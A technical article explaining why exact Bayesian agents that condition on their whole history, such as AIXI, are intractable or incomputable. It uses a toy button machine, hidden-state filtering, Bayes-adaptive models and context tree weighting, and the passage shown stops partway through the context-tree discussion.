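# Why exact Bayesian agents that condition on their whole history, such as AIXI, cannot be computed in practice

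## The agent and the two things it must compute

An exact Bayesian agent is a mathematical model of a decision maker that learns from everything it has done and observed. It starts with a set of hypotheses about how its environment works, updates the probability of each one as it gains experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. AIXI is the limiting case, in which the hypotheses cover every environment that a computer program could simulate. Researchers treat it as a standard of ideal behaviour rather than as a design. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places the theory built around it at the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

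No computer can run AIXI, and even much simpler agents of the same kind can require too much computation to run. To choose an action, such an agent must work out what its history implies about the world, and then what each course of action would probably lead to. Either calculation can grow exponentially, though for different reasons.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a theory of induction that predicts how a sequence will continue by averaging over all the programs that could have produced it, with more weight on the shorter ones. The theory applies when the predictor cannot influence what happens, as in weather forecasting. Sequential decision theory covers how to choose actions when the probabilities are already known, as in backgammon. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) combined the two theories into the agent now called AIXI.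 The vocabulary for dividing up AIXI's computation comes from *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018), which splits an agent's knowledge into a "posterior factor" and a "predictive factor". That paper is about active inference, a theory of perception and action with roots in neuroscience.

### The cycle, and a toy agent

In each cycle $t$, the agent performs an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ contains every action and percept before cycle $t$. An environment $\nu$ is a rule that gives the probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ of the next percept from the history and the latest action.

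Such a rule may use all of the history, so an event in cycle 1 can still matter in cycle 1,000. But as Hutter (2000) points out in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, if the complete history is used as the agent's state, every state occurs at most once in the agent's lifetime. Ordinary reinforcement learning works when there are few states, or when some notion of similarity reduces them to a few. A history-based agent does not start with such a notion.

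A machine has one button and two modes, good and bad, and the agent cannot see which mode it is in. In each cycle the agent waits or presses the button, the mode may flip, and the machine then pays out a coin (reward 1) or nothing (reward 0). A coin comes with probability 0.8 in the good mode and 0.2 in the bad one. The mode flips with probability 0.1 if the agent waited and $\theta$ if it pressed. The agent does not know $\theta$, which is 0.9 if the button is live and 0.1 if it is dead, in which case pressing has the same effect as waiting. At the start, the button is equally likely to be live or dead, and the mode is equally likely to be good or bad.

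This toy agent has two actions, two percepts, two hidden states and one unknown parameter. A harder version lets $\theta$ be any number between 0 and 1. The machine is similar to the tiger problem, a standard test in which a tiger sits behind one of two doors and the agent may listen before it opens one. *Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) reports experiments on a version in which the agent does not know how often it mishears, so it also combines a hidden state with an unknown parameter.

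### Learning: the mixture and its weights

Since the agent does not know which environment it faces, it holds a class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidates and gives each one a positive prior weight. For now, let the weights add up to 1. Its prediction is the mixture $\xi$, the weighted average of what the candidates predict:

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu(h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

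Here $w_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the weight of $\nu$ after the history so far. When the percept $e_t$ arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new weight:

$$w_\nu(h_{1:t}) = w_\nu(h_{<t})\,\frac{\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}$$

A candidate gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the average did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. The agent learns only through this reweighting. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, write the update as a single line inside a loop over the candidates.

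Suppose the toy agent waits and gets a coin, then presses and gets nothing. The coin raises the probability of the good mode from 0.5 to 0.8, but it tells the agent nothing about the button, which it has not yet pressed. The second percept is evidence that the button is live, because pressing a live button would probably have switched the machine out of the good mode. "Nothing" had probability 0.644 if the button was live and 0.356 if it was dead. The mixture gave "nothing" a probability of 0.5, so the weights move from 0.5 each to 0.644 for the live button and 0.356 for the dead one.

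This scheme is appealing because its total expected prediction error is bounded. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) prove in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* that if the true environment is in the class and has prior weight $w$, the expected squared error of the mixture's predictions, summed over all cycles, never exceeds $-\ln w$. For the toy agent that limit is about 0.69, however long it runs, so its predictions must converge on the true ones. With equal weights, the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, reaching about 14 for a million. The agent therefore needs little extra experience to handle a huge class, which is a reason to want one. The bound does not limit the amount of computation needed to average over the class.

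### Planning: expectimax

Good predictions do not yet pick an action. For that the agent looks ahead over a horizon of $m$ cycles and solves

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m-1}}\sum_{e_{t+m-1}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{t+m-1} r_k\Big]\prod_{k=t}^{t+m-1}\xi(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

This is expectimax, which is easiest to read from the inside out. The agent adds up the rewards in each possible future. It then averages over the last percept, keeps the best last action, and repeats this one cycle earlier until it reaches the present. Maximising and averaging alternate because the agent will see each percept before it chooses the next action, so a good plan lets that action depend on what the agent has seen.

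The conditional probabilities in the product depend on the imagined percepts as well as the real ones, so the agent keeps learning within each imagined future. The value it computes for an action that mainly provides information therefore includes the benefit of the better choices it makes possible later, as long as those choices fall within the horizon.

With a horizon of one, the toy agent compares the chance of a coin after pressing, 0.615, with the chance after waiting, 0.356, and presses. With a horizon of two, it must also work out its best second action for each percept that might follow the first. Pressing first yields 1.21 expected coins over the two cycles and waiting first yields 0.95, so it still presses. Its best second action is then to wait, whichever of the two percepts it receives.

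### AIXI

Everything so far holds for any class of candidates. AIXI is the agent that results when $\mathcal{M}$ contains every computable environment and the prior favours simple ones:

$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. An environment that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. (Strictly, the class is a little wider, since it includes rules whose probabilities a program can only approach from below, and the weights may add up to less than 1.) AIXI then chooses by expectimax in the resulting mixture, or, in the shorter definition that Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use, it is the optimal policy in that mixture.

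The guarantee on prediction also holds for AIXI. If the shortest program for the true environment is 100 bits long, the total expected squared error is at most $100\ln 2$, or about 69. AIXI assumes only that its world is computable, and the only parameters to tune are the horizon and the programming language used to measure program length. Veness and colleagues call the mixture over programs the "learning" part of AIXI and the expectimax search the "planning" part, and note that both need approximation.

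### The complete posterior and its two factors

Many Bayesian agents do not use a bare list of environments. Like the toy agent, they have a model with hidden states $s$ and parameters $\theta$. Biehl and colleagues describe what such an agent knows at time $t$ by one object, the complete posterior: the probability of all future percepts, all hidden states past and future, and the parameters, given the history and a planned sequence of actions. If the plan runs to cycle $T$, the complete posterior splits into a product:

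$$p(e_{t:T}, s_{0:T}, \theta \mid a_{t:T}, h_{<t}) = \underbrace{p(e_{t:T}, s_{t:T} \mid a_{t:T}, s_{t-1}, \theta)}_{\text{predictive factor}}\;\underbrace{p(s_{0:t-1}, \theta \mid h_{<t})}_{\text{posterior factor}}$$

The split works because, in these models, the future depends on the past only through the latest hidden state and the parameters. The table shows both factors for the toy agent after its two cycles, with a one-step plan.

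| Button | Current mode | Posterior probability | Chance of a coin if it presses | Chance of a coin if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| live | good | 0.052 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| live | bad | 0.592 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| dead | good | 0.148 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| dead | bad | 0.208 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The posterior probabilities come from the posterior factor, and every new percept changes them. The chances of a coin come from the predictive factor. They depend only on the model, so they are the same in every cycle. Weighting these chances by the posterior probabilities gives 0.615 for pressing and 0.356 for waiting. The posterior factor covers the whole sequence of past modes, but the table simplifies this by summing over the earlier modes and listing only the latest. That sum can take a lot of computation when the history is long.

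An agent like AIXI fits the same scheme, but its uncertainty is about which environment it is in, not about hidden states. Biehl and colleagues show that if the model's hidden state is the history itself, the agent has no hidden past to infer, because it remembers its history exactly. The posterior factor then reduces to the weights $w_\nu$ on the environments, and the updates coincide with those of Hutter's agent.

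The remaining difference between the two formalisms is that Biehl and colleagues score fixed sequences of actions, whereas expectimax scores policies, which can react to percepts received along the way. This does not matter for the toy agent at this moment, because its best second action is the same whatever the machine pays out. In general, a policy can do better than any fixed sequence, and finding the best policy requires a search that branches on percepts as well as actions.

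### Intractable and incomputable

Computer scientists judge an algorithm's efficiency by how fast its resource use grows with the problem size $n$. Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers by the school method takes about $n^2$ steps, which is polynomial growth. Trying every string of $n$ bits takes $2^n$ steps, which is exponential growth. At $n = 10$ these are 100 and 1,024 steps, but at $n = 100$ they are 10,000 and roughly $10^{30}$. Doubling the computer's speed would let the exponential method handle only one more bit in the same time. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares the difference to that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. He concedes that the distinction is rough, because an algorithm that takes $1.00000001^n$ steps would be faster than one that takes $n^{10000}$ at any realistic size. In practice,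 though, polynomial algorithms have nearly always been feasible and exponential ones infeasible.

A problem is intractable if a program could solve it in principle but the time or memory needed grows too fast to be practical. It is incomputable if no program can solve it, however long it runs. One of Aaronson's examples has an incomputable version and a computable one. No program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof in a given formal system such as standard set theory. But a program can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols by trying every string up to that length. It will eventually finish, though for $n = 1{,}000$ not before the universe has decayed into black holes and radiation. Kurt Gödel raised this bounded question in a 1956 letter. He also saw that the time needed to try every string doesn't show that the problem is intractable,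 since a much faster method might exist and it is hard to prove that none does. Likewise, the length of a sum the Bayesian agent must compute shows only how much computation the obvious method takes.

For a finite class of computable environments and a finite horizon, the mixture and expectimax are both finite calculations, so they are computable, though they may be intractable. AIXI itself is incomputable. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) regard limit computability, a weaker condition than computability, as the minimum an ideal agent must satisfy to guide practical work. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a sequence of answers that converges to the correct one. One can stop the program at any time and use its latest answer, but in general there is no way to know how close that answer is.

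## The cost of the past: summing over hidden histories

The memory needed to store a history grows only linearly with time, because each cycle adds one action and one percept. The toy agent needs just two bits per cycle. Working out what the history implies is harder, because an agent with hidden states must consider every sequence of states that could have produced it. Biehl and colleagues conclude that the number of operations grows exponentially with time, which is true of the method they describe. A better method removes the exponential growth in time, but the computation it needs rises steeply with the size of the model.

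### Deriving the posterior factor

The posterior factor is the joint probability of all past hidden states and the parameters, given the history. Bayes' rule turns it into a fraction:

$$p(s_{0:t-1}, \theta \mid h_{<t}) = \frac{p(e_{1:t-1}, s_{0:t-1}, \theta \mid a_{1:t-1})}{p(e_{1:t-1} \mid a_{1:t-1})}$$

The numerator is easy to compute. For one path of hidden states and one value of the parameters, the model supplies every factor:

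$$p(\theta)\,p(s_0 \mid \theta)\prod_{k=1}^{t-1} p(s_k \mid s_{k-1}, a_k, \theta)\,p(e_k \mid s_k, \theta)$$

This is the product of the prior probability of the parameters, the probability of the starting state, and, for each cycle, the probability of the move to the next state and the probability of the percept that followed.

The denominator is the normalising constant, the total probability of the percepts however they came about. To get it, the agent must sum the numerator over all paths and integrate it over all parameter values:

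$$\int p(\theta) \sum_{s_{0:t-1}} p(s_0 \mid \theta)\prod_{k=1}^{t-1} p(s_k \mid s_{k-1}, a_k, \theta)\,p(e_k \mid s_k, \theta)\,d\theta$$

A path contains $t$ states, from $s_0$ to $s_{t-1}$. If each can take $|S|$ values, there are $|S|^t$ paths. For the toy agent, $|S| = 2$, so at $t = 30$, after 29 cycles, there are $2^{30}$ paths, or about 1.07 billion. A computer that handled a billion paths per second would finish in about a second. At $t = 60$ it would need about 37 years, and at $t = 90$ about 39 billion years.

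Even if the agent leaves the probabilities unnormalised, it still has to add them up over all the paths that end in the good mode to find out how likely the machine is to be in that mode now.

### What each path contributes

Biehl and colleagues move the sum outside the integral, so the agent integrates over the parameters separately for each path. For suitable priors, each integral has an exact formula.

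The suitable priors are conjugate. A prior is conjugate to a type of data if the posterior always belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior, so that learning only changes a few numbers. For the probabilities of a finite set of outcomes, the conjugate family is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number $\phi_i$ per outcome and a density at $(p_1, \dots, p_m)$ proportional to $\prod_i p_i^{\phi_i - 1}$. After each outcome $i$ has occurred $n_i$ times, the posterior is the Dirichlet distribution with numbers $\phi_i + n_i$. The agent therefore learns by counting, and it estimates each outcome's probability as that outcome's number divided by the sum of all the numbers. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) describes the Dirichlet as the natural choice for such models and assigns one to each row of their probability tables.

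If every $\phi_i$ is 1, the prior is uniform. The average probability of a particular sequence with counts $n_1, \dots, n_m$, adding up to $n$, is then

$$\frac{n_1!\,n_2!\cdots n_m!}{m(m+1)\cdots(m+n-1)}$$

For example, take a less informed version of the toy agent. It knows that the machine has two modes and that each is equally likely at the start, but none of the other probabilities. It therefore has six unknowns, each with a uniform prior: the chance of a flip for each combination of mode and action, and the chance of a coin in each mode. Suppose the agent waits three times and gets three coins. One possible path is good, good, bad, good. On this path, the machine left the good mode once in two opportunities, which contributes a factor of $1/6$, and left the bad mode at its only opportunity, which contributes $1/2$. The two coins in the good mode contribute $1/3$, and the one coin in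 the bad mode contributes $1/2$. Multiplying these by $1/2$ for the starting mode gives $1/144$ for the path.

So each term is simple arithmetic. The difficulty is the number of terms.

### Known parameters: the forward filter

If the agent knows the parameters, it can avoid the exponential sum. The model is then a hidden Markov model, a chain of hidden states in which each state depends only on the one before and each percept only on the current state. The agent's actions select which transition probabilities apply. *Scalable Text Mining with Sparse Generative Models* (2016) calls summing over all paths the brute-force solution and replaces it with dynamic programming, which computes shared parts of a problem once and reuses the results.

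Many paths pass through the same state at the same time, and from there on the model treats them identically. The agent can therefore add them together at once instead of following each to the end. For each state $s$ it keeps one number, $\alpha_k(s)$, the combined probability of the first $k$ percepts and of being in $s$ after them. It starts with $\alpha_0(s) = p(s_0 = s)$ and updates with

$$\alpha_k(s) = p(e_k \mid s, \theta)\sum_{s'} p(s \mid s', a_k, \theta)\,\alpha_{k-1}(s')$$

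The forward filter moves the sum over paths inside the product, where it becomes a short sum over the previous state. Each cycle takes about $|S|^2$ steps, so a history of $t$ cycles takes about $t|S|^2$. *Statistical Inference in Hidden Markov Models using $k$-segment Constraints* (2013) gives the same rate for the forward-backward recursion, which adds a backward pass, and credits the recursion to Baum and Petrie (1966). For two modes and 29 cycles, the forward filter needs 116 steps instead of a sum over a billion paths.

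The original toy agent does not know whether its button is live or dead, but it can run one filter for each possibility. In the two cycles from the previous section, it waits and gets a coin, then presses and gets nothing. Both filters start at 0.5 for each mode and move to 0.4 for good and 0.1 for bad after the coin. After the press, the filter for a live button gives 0.026 for good and 0.296 for bad, while the filter for a dead button gives 0.074 and 0.104. Multiplying these four numbers by the prior of 0.5 and dividing each product by their total, 0.25, gives the four posterior probabilities in the earlier table. The agent has summed over eight paths for each type of button without listing them.

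An unknown parameter therefore doesn't make the computation impractical if it can take only a few values. With a hundred values, the agent would need a hundred filters, which is still modest.

### Why unknown parameters block the filter

A parameter that can take any value between 0 and 1 would require infinitely many filters. Biehl and colleagues remove the parameter from the calculation by integrating over it first, but this also removes the property that made the filter work.

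*MAP segmentation in Bayesian hidden Markov models* (2020) explains the change with urns. Each state has an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible next state. If the probabilities are known, the chain moves by drawing a ball, going to the state of that colour and putting the ball back. The urn never changes, so the current state is enough to predict the next. Under a Dirichlet prior, the ball goes back with an extra one of the same colour. This extra ball "destroys the Markov property" because each move out of a state changes the odds of later moves out of it.

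Suppose two paths both end in the good mode and both include ten presses made in that mode, but the machine flipped after nine of those presses on the first path and after only one on the second. With a uniform prior, the chance of a flip at the next press is $10/12$ on the first path and $2/12$ on the second. The forward filter would combine the two paths into a single number for "good" and lose this difference, so the agent must track separately what each path implies about the parameters.

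This happens only if the states are also hidden. When the agent can see the state, only one path is possible, so the agent updates a single set of counts. The same is true of AIXI, because it treats the recorded history as the state.

### The Bayes-adaptive agent

*A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) makes these counts part of the state. It starts with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the agent sees the current state, and the next state depends only on that state and the agent's action. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent can pair the state $s$ with its table of Dirichlet counts $\phi$ to form a "hyperstate" $(s, \phi)$. Each transition raises exactly one count by one. The result is a larger decision process, the Bayes-adaptive MDP, whose transition probabilities the agent knows because it can calculate them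 from the counts. Learning becomes part of planning, since an action that improves the counts leads to a more useful hyperstate. The paper traces work on this problem to Richard Bellman's 1961 study of adaptive control.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation instead of seeing the state. The toy machine is a small POMDP. *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs*, by Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau, extended the construction to this case. A hyperstate is now $(s, \phi, \psi)$, where $\phi$ counts transitions and $\psi$ counts observations. The agent cannot see the true counts because it does not know which transitions took place, so it treats the counts as another hidden variable and maintains a probability for each hyperstate.

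The agent still doesn't know the parameters, but it now tracks a discrete unknown instead of a continuous one. Its posterior is a weighted mixture of Dirichlet distributions, with one component for each possible path. To update it, the agent takes each hyperstate with positive probability and each possible next state, adds one to the matching transition and observation counts, and multiplies the weight by the probabilities that the old counts imply.

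Both papers prove by induction that the number of hyperstates with positive probability is at most $|S|^{t+1}$ after $t$ cycles. There are at most $|S|$ hyperstates at the start, and each one leads to at most $|S|$ others in the next cycle. The bound is the same figure as in the derivation above, with time counted from zero. The 2011 paper describes exact updating as "exponential in the history length" and cites the theorem as proof, but the theorem gives only an upper bound, so it does not show that the number of hyperstates grows that fast.

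### Merging paths with equal counts

The agent does not have to store every path separately. For the uninformed agent with its three waits and three coins, the path good, bad, good, good has the same counts as the path good, good, bad, good: one move from good to good, one from good to bad, one from bad to good, two coins in the good mode and one in the bad. Each path therefore contributes the same $1/144$. Both also end in the same mode and give the same predictions, so the agent can store them as one entry with twice the weight and lose no information it needs. In this example, merging such paths reduces 16 paths to 14 entries.

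When two paths lead to the same hyperstate, the update procedure of Ross and colleagues already adds their probabilities together. It therefore stores one entry for each distinct combination of current state and counts, rather than one for each path.

That number is polynomial in $t$. If $n$ events are distributed among the $c$ cells of a table of counts, there are $\binom{n+c-1}{c-1}$ possible tables, which grows like $n^{c-1}$ when $c$ is fixed. Information theorists have long used this fact. *Universal Joint Image Clustering and Registration using Partition Information* (2017) uses it to analyse image alignment, and also cites Whittle's formula for the number of sequences that share a given table of transition counts.

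Whittle's formula is not enough for an agent, because a path must also fit the percepts in the order they arrived. *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (2024) solves this problem for hidden Markov models without actions. For each pair of tables of transition and observation counts, a dynamic program counts the paths that produce that pair given the observed sequence. Multiplying each number of paths by the term those paths share, then summing over all pairs, gives the exact probability of the observations. With $k$ hidden states and $\ell$ possible observations, the total time is $n^{O(k^2 + k\ell)}$, which is polynomial in the history length $n$ when $k$ and $\ell$ are fixed, but with an exponent that grows with the number of table cells.

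If the model is fixed and only the history grows, exact inference about the past therefore does not have to take exponential time. Listing every path does take exponential time, and so does writing out the posterior factor in full, since a table with a separate probability for each path needs $|S|^t$ rows. But the agent can plan without that table, because the predictive factor depends only on the latest hidden state and the parameters, and the merged entries contain everything the history implies about both.

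### The toy agent after 29 cycles

How much merging saves depends on how many probabilities the agent has to learn. The uninformed agent has eight transition cells (two modes, two actions and two next modes) and four observation cells (two modes and two percepts). At $t = 30$ it must distribute 29 transitions among the eight cells and 29 percepts among the four. Allowing for two current modes, the number of entries is at most

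$$2\binom{36}{7}\binom{32}{3} \approx 83 \text{ billion}$$

This is almost 80 times the number of paths, so at this point the bound is useless. It first drops below the number of paths at $t = 41$, and by $t = 60$ it is about 20,000 times smaller.

Merging reduces the number of entries even before $t = 40$. It can never leave more entries than there were paths, and it already removed two of the 16 in the example above. The bound is high because it includes tables that no path could produce. The agent knows how often it pressed and how often it got a coin, which fixes several totals. A path also cannot leave the good mode much more often than it enters it. *On the extendibility of partially and Markov exchangeable binary sequences* (2009) notes that in a two-state sequence with a given starting state, the number of moves out of that state either equals the number of moves back or exceeds it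 by one. The number of percepts received in each mode must also match the number of times the machine entered it.

Suppose the agent pressed in 15 of the 29 cycles and waited in 14, and that 15 cycles produced a coin and 14 produced nothing. These counts leave 60,588 possible transition tables for each current mode. Each table allows at most 15 ways to divide the coins between the modes. The uninformed agent therefore has at most about 1.8 million entries, about 1/600 of the number of paths.

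The harder version of the toy agent, in which only $\theta$ is unknown and can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, does much better because it needs to count only the flips that followed a press. Paths with the same count may have different probabilities because they differ in other ways, but the agent knows the probabilities of those other events and can add the results.

| What the agent does not know, besides the mode | Hidden paths at $t = 30$ | Entries after merging |
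|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.07 billion | 2 |
| whether $\theta$ is 0.1 or 0.9 | 1.07 billion | 4 |
| $\theta$, anywhere from 0 to 1 | 1.07 billion | at most 32 |
| all six flip and coin probabilities | 1.07 billion | at most 1.8 million |

Every row has the same number of paths, so that number is a poor measure of how hard the inference is. The difficulty depends on how much the agent must remember about a path to predict what comes next.

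Merging also changes what the agent should keep in memory. Biehl and colleagues give their agent a perfect memory of past actions and percepts, and note that it must relearn everything from scratch in each cycle. They suggest that a more efficient agent could store a summary of the data and reuse earlier results, but do not pursue this in their paper. The merged entries are such a summary, and the agent can update them one cycle at a time, though for the uninformed agent they take far more space than the 58 bits of raw history.

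### Larger models

Polynomial growth can still be impractical when the exponent is large. The number of transition cells is $|S|^2|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, so doubling the number of hidden states quadruples it. A machine with ten modes, two actions and ten percepts has 200 transition cells and 100 observation cells. The simple bound for this machine drops below the number of paths only at around $t = 200$, when both are close to $10^{200}$. The true number of entries is smaller, but the argument does not show that it is small enough for a computer to handle.

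Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018) note in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* that the exact update is feasible only in very small environments, and that Bayes-adaptive methods of this type do not scale beyond a handful of unknown parameters. Their method exploits structure in the environment. If a state consists of several features, and each feature depends on only a few others, the model needs far fewer counts than a full table. This helps when the world has such structure, although the agent may have to learn that structure too. Hardness theorems from complexity theory address whether a better exact algorithm could avoid the growth with model size.

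Ross and colleagues also show how to stop the growth with time. When a count is large, raising it by one hardly changes the estimated probabilities, so the agent can cap the counts and work with a finite set of hyperstates. They prove that a high enough cap makes the resulting loss of reward as small as desired. The guarantee applies to discounted reward, in which a reward $k$ cycles ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ below 1.

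But the caps it requires are very large. Suppose there are two hidden states, rewards are at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, so that no agent can expect a total discounted reward above 10. To guarantee a loss of no more than 2, the counts for each combination of state and action must be capped at about 100,000 under their formula. An agent with a history of 30 or even 1,000 cycles would never reach that cap, so the cap would not reduce the computation. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the capped model may be intractable even for small problems, and in their experiments they keep only a few hyperstates at a time.

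## The cost of the model class: weighing every candidate environment

Biehl and colleagues define the hidden state as the history itself, which removes the sum over hidden pasts and leaves the agent uncertain only about which environment it is in. The amount of computation the agent needs then depends on how many candidate environments there are and whether it has to weigh them one by one.

### When the state is the history

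Let the state after $k-1$ cycles be the history so far, $s_{k-1} = h_{<k}$. When the agent performs $a_k$ and receives $e_k$, the next state is the old history with both added at the end. Only the percept is uncertain, so the transition probabilities become

$$p(s_k \mid s_{k-1}, a_k, \theta) = \begin{cases} p(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k, \theta) & \text{if } s_k = h_{<k}a_ke_k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

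Each state already contains its percept, so the model no longer needs a separate rule linking states to percepts. Only one path of states fits the recorded history, so counting the conceivable paths would be very misleading. At $t = 30$, the toy agent's state could be any of about $3.8 \times 10^{17}$ histories of up to 29 cycles. This makes roughly $10^{527}$ conceivable paths, and all but one have probability zero.

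The posterior factor shrinks to a distribution over $\theta$ alone:

$$p(\theta \mid h_{<t}) = \frac{p(\theta)\prod_{k=1}^{t-1} p(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(\theta')\prod_{k=1}^{t-1} p(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k, \theta')}$$

Each value of $\theta$ now stands for a complete environment $\nu$, and its posterior probability is the weight $w_\nu(h_{<t})$. Each new percept multiplies the numerator by one more prediction, and this is the weight update given earlier for the mixture. The derivation by Biehl and colleagues covers finitely many states and cycles, so their agent is a finite version of Hutter's, whereas AIXI's model class is infinite.

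The world still has hidden states, so each of the toy agent's two candidates, the live button and the dead one, needs a forward filter to predict the next percept, and each now computes the sum over modes internally. If the flip probabilities were also unknown, the agent would need either a separate candidate for every setting of them or a single candidate that averages over them, which would need the merged counts described earlier. Redefining the state therefore saves work only if the candidates can predict from the history with little computation.

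### One update per candidate

Suppose they can. For each candidate, the agent stores the probability that the candidate gave to all the percepts so far. Veness and colleagues point out that it can bring this number up to date with one multiplication:

$$\nu(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \nu(e_{<t} \mid a_{<t})\;\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

The time per cycle is proportional to $|\mathcal{M}|$, the number of candidates, and does not depend on $t$. A million candidates require a million multiplications per cycle, whether in cycle 10 or cycle 10,000,000. But if a candidate has to reread the whole history to make a prediction, the time it takes grows with every cycle.

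The computation therefore grows much faster with the size of the class than the logarithmic bound on prediction error. Squaring the number of candidates from a million to a trillion doubles the error bound but makes each update a million times slower.

### How many candidates there are

There are $2^l$ strings of $l$ bits, so there are up to $2^l$ programs of that length. A hundred bits is barely enough to store the word "environments", which takes 96 in ordinary text encoding, yet there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ strings of 100 bits. A computer that updated a billion candidates per second would need 40 trillion years to update that many in a single cycle. AIXI*tl*, a version of AIXI with bounded resources, still runs every program below a chosen length in each cycle.

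Programs of limited length are only a small part of what is possible. Consider the deterministic environments with two actions and two percepts, like those of the toy agent. In such an environment the earlier actions fix the earlier percepts, so it is enough to specify one percept for each sequence of actions. Over $m$ cycles there are $2 + 4 + \dots + 2^m = 2^{m+1} - 2$ such sequences, and therefore

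$$2^{\,2^{m+1}-2}$$

environments. That is 4 for one cycle, 64 for two, 16,384 for three and about $10^{616}$ for ten. The growth is doubly exponential, because the exponent itself grows exponentially. Limiting the agent's memory doesn't prevent this. A deterministic rule that uses only the last $D$ bits of the history must assign an output to each of $2^D$ contexts, so there are $2^{2^D}$ such rules. For $D = 8$ that is about $10^{77}$.

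### Size alone does not settle the cost

If the agent gives equal weight to every deterministic environment in the count above, it can compute the exact mixture without summing. After any history, half of the environments that fit it predict a coin next and half predict no coin, so the probability of a coin is always 0.5.

The agent can skip the sum because its prior makes the percept after one sequence of actions independent of the percept after any other. This independence also prevents it from learning anything, because no history occurs twice and what happened after one gives no information about what will happen after the next. A useful class has to connect different histories, and it is hard to do this without making the agent go through the candidates individually.

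Aslanides and colleagues ran into this problem with a small maze. Their agent moves on a grid of tiles and receives a reward each cycle, along with four bits showing which neighbouring tiles are walls. With two types of tile, a 6 × 6 grid has $2^{36}$ possible layouts, or about 70 billion. They decided against storing a weight for every layout because the list would not fit in memory. At eight bytes per weight, it would take up 550 gigabytes, and the list for a 7 × 7 grid would take up 4,500 terabytes.

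An agent in a grid maze can avoid weighing every possible layout in two ways. First, it can be given the layout and be uncertain only about where the reward is, which leaves $N^2$ candidates in an $N \times N$ grid. Second, it can remain uncertain about the layout but keep a separate distribution for each tile instead of a weight for each layout. The probability of a whole layout is then the product of the probabilities of its tiles. Each percept changes only a few of these distributions, so the update takes the same time however large the maze is. For a 6 × 6 grid, 36 small distributions replace 70 billion weights.

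The second model is still Bayesian, and it does generalise, because what the agent learns about a tile remains useful whenever the agent returns to it. But the model works only because the designers knew that the world was a grid and which percepts concerned which tiles.

### Context tree weighting

Context tree weighting needs much less knowledge of this kind. *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) introduced it as a way to compress binary sequences. It is the main counterexample to the idea that exact Bayesian averaging over a huge class must require a lot of computation.

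Its candidates are prediction suffix trees. To use one, you start at the root and read the history backwards from the most recent bit, taking the branch that matches each bit until you reach a leaf. The leaf holds the probability that the next bit is 1. In one example from Willems and colleagues, this probability is 0.1 if the last bit was 1. If the last bit was 0, the probability also depends on the bit before it, and is 0.3 if that bit was 1 and 0.5 if it was 0. The tree therefore uses one bit of history after a 1 and two bits after a 0.

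Such trees can be much smaller than a full table of contexts. *Bayesian context trees* (Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three symbols and a memory of five steps, where a tree with 13 leaves needs 26 parameters while the full table needs 486.

There are nevertheless a great many trees. A tree of depth at most $D$ is either a single leaf or a root with two subtrees of depth at most $D-1$, so the number of trees satisfies

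$$N_D = 1 + N_{D-1}^2, \qquad N_0 = 1$$

Each extra level of depth roughly squares the number of trees, which is 2, 5, 26 and 677 for depths one to four and about $2^{150}$ for depth eight.

The agent knows neither the right tree nor the probabilities at its leaves, so it has to average over both. The leaves are the easy part. If a context has been followed by $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator gives the next bit a probability of

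$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}$$

of being 1. This is the Dirichlet counting from the previous section, with starting numbers of $1/2$ instead of 1. Multiplying the successive estimates gives the probability of all the bits that followed the context, which depends only on the two counts:

$$\mathrm{KT}(a,b) = \frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac32\cdots(a-\tfrac12)\;\cdot\;\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac32\cdots(b-\tfrac12)}{(a+b)!}$$

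A tree's probability for the whole sequence is the product of these numbers over its leaves.

Each tree $M$ has prior weight $2^{-\Gamma(M)}$, where $\Gamma(M)$ is the number of nodes in the tree, not counting leaves at the maximum depth. $\Gamma(M)$ is also the number of bits needed to describe the tree in a simple code that uses a 1 for each node that branches and a 0 for each leaf above the maximum depth. Like AIXI's prior, this prior favours candidates with short descriptions.

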